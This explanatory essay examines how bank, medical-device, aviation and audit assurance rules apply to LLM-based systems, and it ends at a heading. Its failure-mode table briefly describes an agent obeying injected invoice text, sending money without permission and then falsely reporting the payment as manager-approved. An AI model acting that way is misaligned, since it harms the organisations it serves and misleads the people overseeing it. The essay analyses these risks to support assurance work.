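# Applying older software assurance rules to systems built on language models

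## What assurance rules check, and how language models differ from the software they were written for

Software assurance means gathering evidence that someone other than the developer can examine, to justify confidence that a computer system behaves acceptably. Banks do this for the models that estimate loan losses, device makers for the software in infusion pumps, aircraft manufacturers for flight controls, and cloud suppliers for the systems that hold their customers' data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, similarly defines assurance in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* as all the activities and records that give "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable".

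The rules that govern this work were developed between the late 1970s and the early 2010s for programs that people wrote line by line, or for statistical models with a known formula. The same industries now build products on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which developers train on large amounts of text so that it produces text in response to text. An LLM-based system is the deployed product, which includes the model and its instructions, data sources, tools and surrounding software. Whether the older rules can give justified confidence in such a system depends on what they require and on the assumptions behind them.

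### Four families of rules

In US banking the subject is called model risk management, a bank's process for finding, testing and limiting the harm that wrong or misused models can cause. Two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, described the practice in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes LLMs, from its scope. Most models go into use once the bank's own validators approve them, without a licence from a supervisor, and examiners look at how the bank manages the risk.

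The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Manufacturers must run a quality system, and they usually need the agency's agreement before selling all but the lowest-risk products. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, lists three routes to that agreement. High-risk devices need premarket approval. Devices of low to moderate risk can go through a 510(k) notification if a comparable device, called the predicate, is already on the market, or a De Novo request if none is. A manufacturer that succeeds on any route can sell the device in the United States for a stated intended use.

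Aircraft software follows DO-178C, a standard from the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the standard sorts software into levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, from Level A, with the most rigorous objectives, down to Level E, with none. It applies to companies seeking approval for an aircraft, engine, propeller or piece of equipment that contains software. Meeting the standard counts towards approval of that product, but the software is not certified separately.

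Cloud suppliers and other service companies mostly face security audits. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls, the measures it says it operates, such as restricting who can log in. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains management's assertion about its system and a certified public accountant's opinion on whether the description is fair, whether the controls are suitably designed and, in some engagements, whether they worked. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants presents such reports in *System and Organization Controls* as a way for customers to assess the risks of outsourcing. SOC 2 leads only to a report, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out, whereas ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, leads to a certificate. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, and its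 authorisation allows a supplier to seek federal customers.

### Law, guidance, standard and attestation

These texts differ in legal force, which affects how freely a company can substitute another method when the usual one does not fit. The device quality rules in the Code of Federal Regulations are law. Guidance is an agency's account of how to meet the law, or of what it regards as good practice. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) opens with a notice that it binds neither the agency nor the public, and that another approach is acceptable if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. Bank supervisors went further in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to their letter, contains no enforceable standards, and non-compliance with it will not bring supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act against violations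 of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk.

A consensus standard is a text agreed by a committee, usually of companies, regulators and researchers. It has no legal force until a contract or a regulator gives it some. The FAA gave DO-178C limited legal force in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular it lists as active. The circular recognises the standard as one acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, though an applicant that chooses this means must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, takes the same position in its counterpart to the circular, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety and to have the agency's approval.

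The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) made ISO 13485, the international standard on device makers' quality management, part of the binding regulation on February 2, 2026. The standard applies except where it conflicts with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act or the rules under it.

SOC 2 is a private attestation in which one accounting firm gives its opinion, and it matters mainly because customers will not sign a contract without it. An ISO 27001 certificate works in much the same way. FedRAMP uses similar methods but is backed by a federal statute.

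### The argument the rules share

The four families differ, but they rest on much the same reasoning, which the rule-writers seldom spelled out. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway observed in 2012 that the previous edition of the avionics standard gives little or no rationale for how any particular objective contributes to its purpose. Holloway and Graydon later reconstructed the missing reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence, through stated assumptions, to a conclusion about a system. The reasoning behind the other families can be set out the same way, though this format fits security audits least well because their conclusions concern an organisation's controls more than a program's behaviour.

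Assurance starts with a written statement of what the system should do. The FDA says validation cannot be completed without a software requirements specification. SR 11-7 called for a clear statement of purpose, and a SOC 2 audit starts from management's description of its own system. Reviewers then check everything against that statement, so it has to include everything that matters. For aircraft, Holloway explains that meeting the requirements ensures safety only if they already include everything safety needs, and DO-178C leaves that job to a separate process. Up to 2012, no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. The software did what it was designed to do, so the problem was in the requirements.

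Assurance rules also check that software was built through a controlled process. According to the FDA, the vast majority of software problems come from errors in design and development, and a company cannot "test quality into" a program after writing it. The rules therefore cover plans, design reviews and traceability, which means documented links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that implement and check it. Such a process controls the software's behaviour if that behaviour comes from decisions that people made and can explain. The FAA says explicitly that conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design.

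Then the developer gathers evidence from tests, inspections, analyses and, for bank models, comparisons of past estimates with actual outcomes. In 2002 the FDA wrote that most software is too complex to test exhaustively, that a developer "cannot test forever", and that validation is largely a matter of reaching a "level of confidence". Reaching that level requires that the tested cases resemble the untested ones, that a test that passes today would pass again tomorrow, and that someone can tell a right output from a wrong one.

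Someone who did not build the system should examine this evidence. The FDA wrote that "self-validation is extremely difficult." The Federal Reserve wanted validators with no stake in the result, and asked for "effective challenge", which depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Even independent reviewers may be of little use if they cannot see the design or understand it.

Approval applies to one version of a product. The FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7 per cent, to software failures. In 192 of those cases, a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect. The agency therefore wants developers to re-establish validation after any change, however small, and the FAA asks them to analyse a change's impact before deciding what to verify again. Developers can comply only if they know when the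 product changes and can keep it fixed between changes.

Finally, the organisation monitors the system in use. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year and to check whether products, clients or market conditions had changed from those the developers assumed. Such monitoring catches failures that leave a trace, such as a crash, a complaint, or a default the model had not predicted.

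### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. The usual conversion is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

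where z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator or supplier chooses. Suppose that only three candidates matter and that their scores are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent; at 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2. A random draw from these probabilities can send the same question down different paths, and a lower temperature makes that rarer.

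The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with real text and changes the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. No one writes a rule about drug doses or credit limits. Researchers can explain parts of the resulting arithmetic, but not in the way a design document explains a program.

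Most companies build an LLM product by adding instructions, documents and sometimes tools to a foundation model, a general-purpose model that a supplier often runs on its own computers. If the tools let the system act, for instance by sending a payment, the product is an agent.

### Where the assumptions come under strain

Because training produces the model's behaviour, the link between requirement and implementation weakens. A hospital can still write "summarise only what the doctor and patient said", but no component of the model implements that requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE, which are drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft, compare traditional and machine-learning engineering in a presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Traditional engineers work from knowledge, design things that other people can read and audit, and trace source code to functional requirements.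 Machine-learning engineers work from data, and the resulting detailed design cannot be directly understood or directly traced to a functional need. Control over the data is a partial substitute, but it is hard to achieve with LLMs because, as the FDA notes, the datasets are often so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them.

Open-ended input makes it harder to infer from tested cases how a system will handle untested ones. Older software also had more possible inputs than anyone could try, but a tester could read the code, see that it treated all withdrawals below a limit alike, and test only a few of them. An LLM accepts free text and has no visible branches that show which inputs it treats alike. As the FDA points out, slightly different phrasing can change its response, so a tester can't assume that two requests that look equivalent will be handled the same way.

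A passed test is weaker evidence when a program's output varies. If the program draws tokens at random, one good answer is only a sample of what the system does with that input, and the next answer may differ. Operators can reduce the variation, but for some products they do not want to. The FDA observes that makers may intend a device to give variable outputs for the same inputs. One consultation may also have many acceptable summaries, which makes it harder to define a pass.

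An assurance argument starts from a stated use, but a foundation model has many uses. In the FDA's example, one foundation model could underlie both a tool that finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The manufacturer narrows the use with instructions and filters. If those restrictions fail, users can still reach capabilities the manufacturer did not ask for, and the FDA may struggle to tell where the intended use ends. This matters legally as well as technically, because the intended use helps determine whether a product is a medical device and which controls apply to it.

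An LLM receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, which can include the operator's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a retrieved web page. In conventional software, programmers can keep commands separate from data, for example by passing a customer's name to a database in a field that the database never executes. Developers mark the parts of an LLM's input and train the model to give the operator's part priority, but that priority is learned behaviour. Security controls on who may log in or change the code rely on outsiders having no other way to command the system. Someone who can get a document into an LLM's input may be able to command the system through that document.

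Relying on an outside supplier can make it harder to review a model independently and to keep its version fixed. The FDA warns that a device maker that builds on a foundation model may be unable to learn its architecture, training method or data, and may have little control over changes to it. Both problems predate LLMs. In 2002 the FDA was already telling manufacturers that they remain responsible for off-the-shelf software in their devices, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology. But an LLM supplier that hosts the model can change the central component of many products at once, without their makers installing anything.

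### Narrower machine learning

Many AI systems fit more of these assumptions than language models do. For example, an image classifier that marks a chest X-ray as "suspicious" or "not suspicious" takes input in a fixed format and chooses its output from a closed list. It has one purpose, and specialists can label a set of images with the right answers in advance. In normal operation, the same image gives the same result. The FDA regards such models as generally reproducible, "even if not fully explainable or transparent". Text printed on the X-ray might mislead the classifier, but it could not make it do something else, such as send an email.

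A traditional credit score is simpler still. It combines a limited number of facts about an applicant, each with a known weight, into an estimate of the chance of default. The bank can later compare that estimate with whether the borrower repaid. The score closely fits the Federal Reserve's 2011 definition of a model as a method for processing input data into quantitative estimates.

Narrow models share some of this difficulty. A neural network that classifies runways also learns its behaviour, and its parameters are no easier to trace to requirements than a language model's. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint committee of standards developers reviewed existing aerospace standards against typical machine-learning practice. Warwick reported in Aviation Week, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, that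 the committee found those standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

The FAA draws a separate distinction between "learned" AI, whose parameters stay fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. An LLM can be learned AI. If the operator controls a fixed copy, the version can stay the same even though the outputs vary. A developer can also restrict an LLM-based system to choosing among five labels, so that it produces the output of a classifier but still accepts open-ended input.

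### Failure modes

A failure mode is a specific way a system goes wrong. The table defines the main ones for LLM-based systems. The visit summary and herbal remedy examples come from the FDA, and the others are hypothetical.

| Failure mode | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation (hallucination) | Fluent output that is false or unsupported | A tool that summarises a doctor's visit adds a diagnosis that nobody raised. |
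| Out-of-scope output | Output that goes beyond the system's intended use | An app for looking up known interactions between herbs and drugs directs a patient to a different combination as treatment. |
| Inconsistency | Materially different answers to the same or an equivalent question | A lending assistant tells one clerk that an applicant qualifies and tells another, who words the question differently, the opposite. |
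| Uneven performance (bias) | Worse results for some groups of people than for others | A symptom checker misses more emergencies when patients write in a second language. |
| Prompt injection | Text in the input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator | A supplier's invoice contains the words "mark this as approved", and the system approves it. |
| Data disclosure | Output of information that the recipient has no right to see | A support chatbot includes another customer's address in its reply. |
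| Unauthorised action | A step that an agent takes through a tool without permission for it | An agent with the task of drafting a refund sends the money. |
| Unnoticed regression | Worse performance after a change, with no visible error | After a supplier updates its model, a claims assistant starts to leave out policy exclusions. |

Several of these can occur in one incident. The invoice could lead an agent to make a payment, and the agent could then describe the payment as approved by a manager in its summary of the day's work. No program would have to crash, and the software error log could be empty.

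## Independent validation of bank models

US banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. The main check on such a model is a review by people at the bank who did not build it. From 2011 to 2026, these reviewers worked from SR 11-7, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued as Bulletin 2011-12. According to the OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), this bulletin replaced one from 2000 on validation (checking that a model is fit for its intended use). Between the two bulletins, banks had applied models to more complex products and to measuring risk across the whole enterprise, partly because of new capital rules.

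The agencies kept the emphasis on validation but extended the guidance to how banks develop, use and govern models. The Federal Reserve said model risk arises when a model contains errors or when a bank misuses a sound model, for instance by applying it to a market it was not designed for. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will miss this kind of misuse.

The guidance's definition of a model allowed inputs based entirely on expert judgement, as long as the output was a number. The definition excluded more qualitative methods, but the agencies still expected banks to apply "a rigorous control process" to them. Banks could dispute whether an LLM was a model because it calculates with numbers but produces text.

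### Effective challenge

SR 11-7 made effective challenge its guiding principle. The Federal Reserve defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence.

Reviewers have the right incentives if they gain nothing from approving the model. Banks can help by separating validators from developers and by tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. The agencies did not want to rely on the model's users to review it, because users are less likely to question a result that favours them, such as when a model overvalues a trader's own positions.

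Competence means technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence means someone acts on the findings. The agencies suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or its use. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should either fix them before using the model or use it only under very tight constraints. The 2026 replacement for SR 11-7 excludes generative AI but keeps effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve now describes in terms of expertise, independence and organisational standing.

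LLMs make some of these conditions harder to meet than others. A bank can give the validators of an LLM the same independence and pay as its other validators. Competence is harder to secure, because even specialists cannot explain most of what happens inside the model. Validators also have limited influence over a supplier's model, since they can block the bank from using it but usually cannot make the supplier change it.

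### Validating a credit score

SR 11-7 divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. All three suit a credit score that estimates an applicant's chance of defaulting within two years.

Validators assess conceptual soundness by reading the design documentation and asking why each variable is there. The ratio of debt to income is obviously connected to default and has plenty of published research behind it, but the developer would have to justify a variable such as the applicant's brand of phone. Validators also check that the data used to build the score resemble the bank's own applicants. Then they try sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how the output changes. If an extra $50 of debt doubles the estimated risk, the score is probably unstable.

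Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank puts the score into use. Staff verify that the input data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also compare the score with a benchmark, such as data from a credit bureau, and study overrides, cases in which a loan officer sets the score aside. If overrides are frequent or consistently lead to better decisions, the score probably needs revision.

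Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. The best-known form, back-testing, uses data from a period that was not used to build the model. Suppose a credit-scoring model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5 per cent chance of default. The bank should expect about 50 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the number will fall between about 36 and 64 in 95 per cent of such groups. If 80 borrowers defaulted, the bank would need to find out why. The developers may have left out an important variable, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once, so that their defaults were not independent.

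Even here the evidence is incomplete. Banks wait two years for the full result, so they also track early signs such as missed payments, and they never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. But they do see many outcomes that neither the developer nor the validator controls.

### Validating a news summariser

Banks also have to check whether their customers have links to financial crime. One way is to search the news, which compliance staff call adverse media screening. Keyword searches produce many false alarms, and reading every result by hand is slow, which makes an LLM attractive for the task.

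*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system from the University of Luxembourg that searches the web for a person's name, retrieves the top ten results and splits the pages into passages. For each page, an LLM then rates from 0 to 1 its confidence that the page describes the right person, how negative the description is and how risky the activity is. The system uses these ratings to produce an overall risk score and a written summary of the reasons.

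A validator can assess a credit score's conceptual soundness by examining the reasons for expecting debt to predict default. There is no comparable account of why a network with billions of parameters turns ten articles into one particular summary. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), who work at Wells Fargo but write in their own names, report in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* that banks, like device makers, also have trouble reviewing the training data because the datasets are large and suppliers are secretive.

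A validator can still review the bank's own design choices, and object to them, without knowing anything about the network's parameters. The Luxembourg system reads only the top ten search results, so a court report that ranks eleventh never reaches the LLM. It also reads only English-language sources and gives an old accusation the same weight as a recent one.

Outcomes analysis has a more basic problem, because a summary makes no prediction to compare with later events. If prosecutors later charge the customer, the charge doesn't show whether the summary reported the articles correctly. An accurate summary of false newspaper stories could describe an innocent person as a fraudster. To check the summary, someone has to read the articles and compare it with them.

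Chernakov and colleagues got round this by testing the system on groups of people whose risk they thought they knew. With three LLMs, mean scores ranged from 0.015 to 0.029 for prolific computer scientists, the low-risk group, and from 0.73 to 0.863 for people under US sanctions. Politicians and other public officeholders scored between 0.06 and 0.09, and people on regulators' watchlists scored about 0.17. This is good evidence that the system can rank groups. It is weaker evidence about individual cases, because the two extremes are easy to tell apart and a bank's difficult customers lie between them. The group averages also don't show how often the written reasons are wrong. The researchers warn that the system may confuse people who share a name and that the LLM may invent plausible justifications.

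Ongoing monitoring has the same difficulty. A bank can log response times and failed searches automatically, but it needs a person or program to grade the summaries month after month to find out whether they have become less accurate.

### What bank validators do instead

Bhattacharyya and colleagues apply each part of SR 11-7 to generative AI and propose substitutes where the usual tests do not fit. They present a framework rather than results, but it is unusually specific about what a bank validator would do.

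They suggest that validators review the published research on the chosen foundation model and ask developers to justify the instructions and settings, instead of reviewing the model's theory. Validators can also explain a single summary by tracing each fact in it back to a passage in the source. They regard explaining the model's behaviour in general as a much harder problem that needs considerable research.

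Sensitivity analysis carries over better to language models. The validator replaces words in an article with synonyms, adds spelling mistakes or changes the order of the retrieved documents, and then checks whether the summary still means the same thing. The validator doesn't need a perfect summary for comparison, because the two versions should agree with each other. The test can't detect a mistake that appears in both.

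Validators use human ratings in place of later outcomes. Raters read a sample of summaries alongside the sources and judge whether each one covers the key points, represents the facts accurately and reads coherently. The sample has to represent the range of documents the bank handles, so the Wells Fargo team suggests using another model to group documents by meaning and sampling from every group. Relying on people alone can be prohibitively expensive, so validators also use LLMs as graders.

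Some automated checks look only for confabulation. One uses a language classifier to test whether a sentence in a summary contradicts its source. Another has an LLM list the key facts in a summary, turn them into questions and answer those questions independently. A third generates several answers to the same request and treats disagreement among them as a warning, on the theory that invented details vary from one attempt to the next. This third check misses errors that the system repeats, such as mistaking a customer for a convicted namesake every time. The Wells Fargo team says people must always check a sample and measure how often such tools err.

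Validators also compare the system with a challenger, an alternative that could do the same job. It might be a larger LLM, or a simpler program that only copies key sentences from the articles. If the simpler program does nearly as well, the bank has to justify the extra complexity. The Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that a close match with a benchmark, such as a challenger, can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". The risk is greater when both systems are LLMs that learned from much of the same text.

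The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed regulators, banks and technology suppliers for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that financial institutions used generative AI in limited cases, generally to help employees with tasks such as searching internal policies or summarising customer calls. Representatives of one large bank said confabulation was a key reason banks did not use it for work that needs high accuracy, such as deciding on loans.

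### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If an LLM grades another LLM's summaries, the bank has two systems that make mistakes. Suppose that 2 per cent of summaries are wrong. The grader detects 90 per cent of the wrong ones, a rate that statisticians call its sensitivity, and passes 90 per cent of the right ones, which is its specificity. Out of 1,000 summaries, it would give these results:

| | Wrong summaries | Right summaries | Total |
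|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Grader passes | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The grader therefore reports an error rate of 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6 per cent, almost six times the true figure. Most summaries are correct, so the tenth of them that the grader wrongly flags outnumber all the real errors. Staff who follow up the 116 flags in 1,000 summaries will find a real mistake in only 18. The false alarms can also make a decline in quality hard to notice. If the true error rate doubled to 4 per cent, the reported rate would rise only from 11.6 to 13.2 per cent, which a manager could easily take for noise.

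A bank that knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards. The observed rate equals sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.8, or 2 per cent. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM graders, with confidence intervals that also allow for uncertainty about the grader's error rates.

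Researchers already use the correction outside banking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review at Nature-family journals, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study used those rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates stayed the same throughout.

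### When the correction fails

The formula fails when a grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the denominator is then zero. Such a grader flags right and wrong summaries equally often, so its reports contain no information about the true rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula can also give impossible answers. If the grader in the example reported 8 per cent, the corrected rate would be minus 2.5 per cent. A result well below zero suggests that the assumed sensitivity or specificity does not fit the new data.

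Small errors in the assumed rates matter most when real mistakes are rare. From the same observed rate of 11.6 per cent, a bank would calculate a true error rate of 4.4 per cent if it assumed the grader's specificity was 92 per cent, but minus 0.5 per cent if it assumed 88 per cent.

Estimating specificity that precisely takes a lot of human work. Suppose the bank wants to know the true error rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. By Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to label about 5,200 correct summaries to measure the grader's specificity well enough, even if the grader could mark an unlimited number. If people graded a random sample of summaries instead, about 750 would be enough. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the grader in this example saves no labour on a single estimate. Lee and colleagues likewise find that the advantage over human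 grading depends on the true rate and on the grader's accuracy. An LLM grader saves labour if the bank can measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for many months.

Reuse is safe only if the error rates also hold for the new material, and they may not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLMs grade two other models' answers to mathematics and biology questions. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. For one grader, it was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, one comparison gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. A bank that compares its current summariser with a challenger could make the same mistake if it measured the grader's error rates only on the current one. Fiedler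 recommends measuring them separately for each model, though this reduces the amount of work that reuse saves.

The formula for correcting a grader's observed error rate cannot account for missed errors when the grader reports none. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared an automated quality check with a full human review of conversations handled by an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people had found. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. With an observed rate of zero and no false alarms, the formula gives a corrected rate of zero for any sensitivity above zero, and is undefined if sensitivity is zero.

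The LLM grader in that system had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected faults in 125. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts went under brand voice. Its scores also did not feed into the check that could fail a conversation, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests. A bank validator would recognise this as a lack of influence, because nothing in the process required anyone to act on the grader's findings. The agent handled coffee orders, and its makers could repair that fault by changing the check. A bank could make the same error if its grading form had a box for tone but none for "wrong person".

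### The dispute over the 2011 principles

Defenders of SR 11-7 can point out that it already covers much of this. The Federal Reserve told banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking where a supplier kept its code secret, and it allowed expert judgement in outcomes analysis. It told banks that could not validate a model properly before using it to record this, tell users and senior managers, and add other safeguards. The Wells Fargo proposals fit fairly easily within these provisions. GAO also concluded that the bank regulators' principles applied to all types of model, including AI, and generally matched the leading practices in the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

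Banks mostly complained about how examiners used the guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, told the White House that the guidance still provided an effective foundation but that supervisors interpreted it inconsistently. It wanted examiners to look at a model's actual risk rather than whether a bank had "faithfully recreated each detail" of a control framework. It said banks could face criticism of their governance even when no harmful output had occurred or was likely. It also objected to independent review of the lowest-risk models. Banks, it reported, struggled to get even part of the expected information from AI suppliers, particularly small banks dealing with large suppliers.

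The agencies had told banks to tailor the guidance to their size and risks, so they weren't asking for a uniform checklist. But the trade group has a point, because many sections read like a list of requirements and a cautious examiner could treat them as one. The available record shows fairly light enforcement. GAO counted 17 formal OCC findings related to AI, known as matters requiring attention, between fiscal year 2020 and its report in May 2025. An OCC review of seven large banks from 2019 to 2023 produced none, and many of the banks had satisfactory risk management. Some had rated their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent review, and all seven gave limited information about how they tested for bias. These figures don't measure the delays that banks complain about, and much of the period predates the spread of LLMs.

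Judging models by their results is reasonable for credit scoring, since bad loans eventually show up in the accounts. It works less well for a news summariser, where an omitted conviction may never be noticed. If no one has been grading the summaries, an examiner can learn very little from the absence of known harm and may have only the bank's process to examine.

SR 11-7 was broad because it left the numbers to each bank. It did not specify how many summaries people should read or what error rate is acceptable, so a validator could satisfy its general terms with a sample far too small to detect a 2 per cent error rate. The National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, has leaned towards narrower rules. Its guidance on model risk covered only models of interest rate risk, and GAO recommended extending it to a wider range. CU Times (2025) reported that in July 2025 the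 agency concluded that guidance for specific uses of AI would be more effective, and said that any new requirements would go through formal rulemaking.

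## Which AI systems bank supervisors' rules cover

Bank validators usually work from an inventory of the models their bank uses or is building. Once a system is in the inventory, someone owns it, rates its risk and schedules its validation. If staff decide that a system is not a model, it may still go through a security or legal review, but no one has to check systematically whether its output is right. Much of what a bank checks therefore depends on how its supervisors define a model.

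Mistakes in classification can last a long time because so many people rely on the label. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of credit ratings in the early 2000s, when investors and regulators for a time treated everything rated AAA as low risk, including both ordinary corporate bonds and complex securities assembled from riskier slices of other debt. A definition of "model" can similarly group unlike systems together, or it can exclude a risky system.

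### The 2011 and 2026 definitions

SR 11-7 counted a method as a model only if it produced quantitative estimates by applying statistical, economic or financial "theories, techniques, and assumptions". The April 2026 replacement, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13, has a narrower definition. It drops the words "techniques, and assumptions" and requires a model to be "complex", a term the Federal Reserve does not define. The Federal Reserve excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

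The agencies also narrowed their definition of model risk. In 2011 it meant the potential for adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation. It now means the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A screening tool that wrongly describes a customer as a fraudster may harm the customer badly while costing the bank very little.

The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion mark if it has many complex models or unusual activities. Banks have more freedom than before in how they handle the models that remain covered. The guidance no longer calls for an annual review, and each bank now decides when to validate a model based on the model's purpose, method and rate of change. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than record it and watch for changes that would make it material.

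The footnote excludes both generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. They also confirm that the principles apply to other AI models, so a neural network that scores card transactions for fraud is still covered.

The agencies withdrew several older texts at the same time. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these included its examiners' handbook on model risk, its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering law. The agencies therefore withdrew two texts that might have applied to an adverse media tool built on an LLM, the general guidance and the more specific 2021 statement.

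### Four systems under both definitions

The table applies the two definitions to four hypothetical systems.

| System | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score that estimates the chance of default | Covered | Covered, if it is "complex" |
| Spreadsheet that adds up loan balances | Not covered, because it applies no theory and estimates nothing | Expressly excluded as simple arithmetic |
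| LLM that summarises news about a customer | Disputed, because the output is text | Excluded as generative AI |
| LLM agent that sends payments | Probably not covered, because the output is an action and not an estimate | Excluded as agentic AI |

A bank would struggle to exclude a credit score it uses to decide thousands of loans, since the agencies say that their principles apply to traditional statistical models. There is some room for argument because a traditional scorecard uses simple arithmetic to add up points, but statisticians chose those points by studying past defaults.

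The spreadsheet is harder to classify if it does more than add. For example, an analyst might multiply the total by an assumed loss rate of 3 per cent to forecast next year's losses. This assumption and the resulting estimate could make the spreadsheet a model under the 2011 wording, though it is probably just arithmetic under the 2026 wording. The change will spare banks a lot of paperwork, but an error in the loss rate could cost them more than an error in many complex models.

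The 2026 guidance ends the dispute over whether the summariser's text can be a quantitative estimate. The University of Luxembourg's screening system also produces numerical risk scores, which strengthened the case for covering it under the 2011 definition. Those scores no longer matter because the exclusion depends on the kind of technology. If a bank built two tools to sort customers into the same three risk groups, one with conventional statistics and the other with an LLM, the guidance would cover only the statistical one.

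Banks often combine LLMs with conventional models. A lender might use an LLM to read an applicant's income from payslips and then feed the figure into a conventional credit-scoring model. The rules cover only the scoring model. But the Federal Reserve counts input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk, so a careful validator would still test how often the LLM misreads a payslip.

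Neither text covers the payment agent, even though it is the only one of the four that can move money by itself. Replacing its LLM with fixed rules would not change that, because the 2026 guidance also excludes deterministic software with no statistical or financial theory behind it. Such software has always caused losses, though it isn't a model, and banks manage it through other controls, such as payment limits and access rights. An LLM agent needs those controls too, but they don't test whether it chooses the right payment.

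### Between April and November

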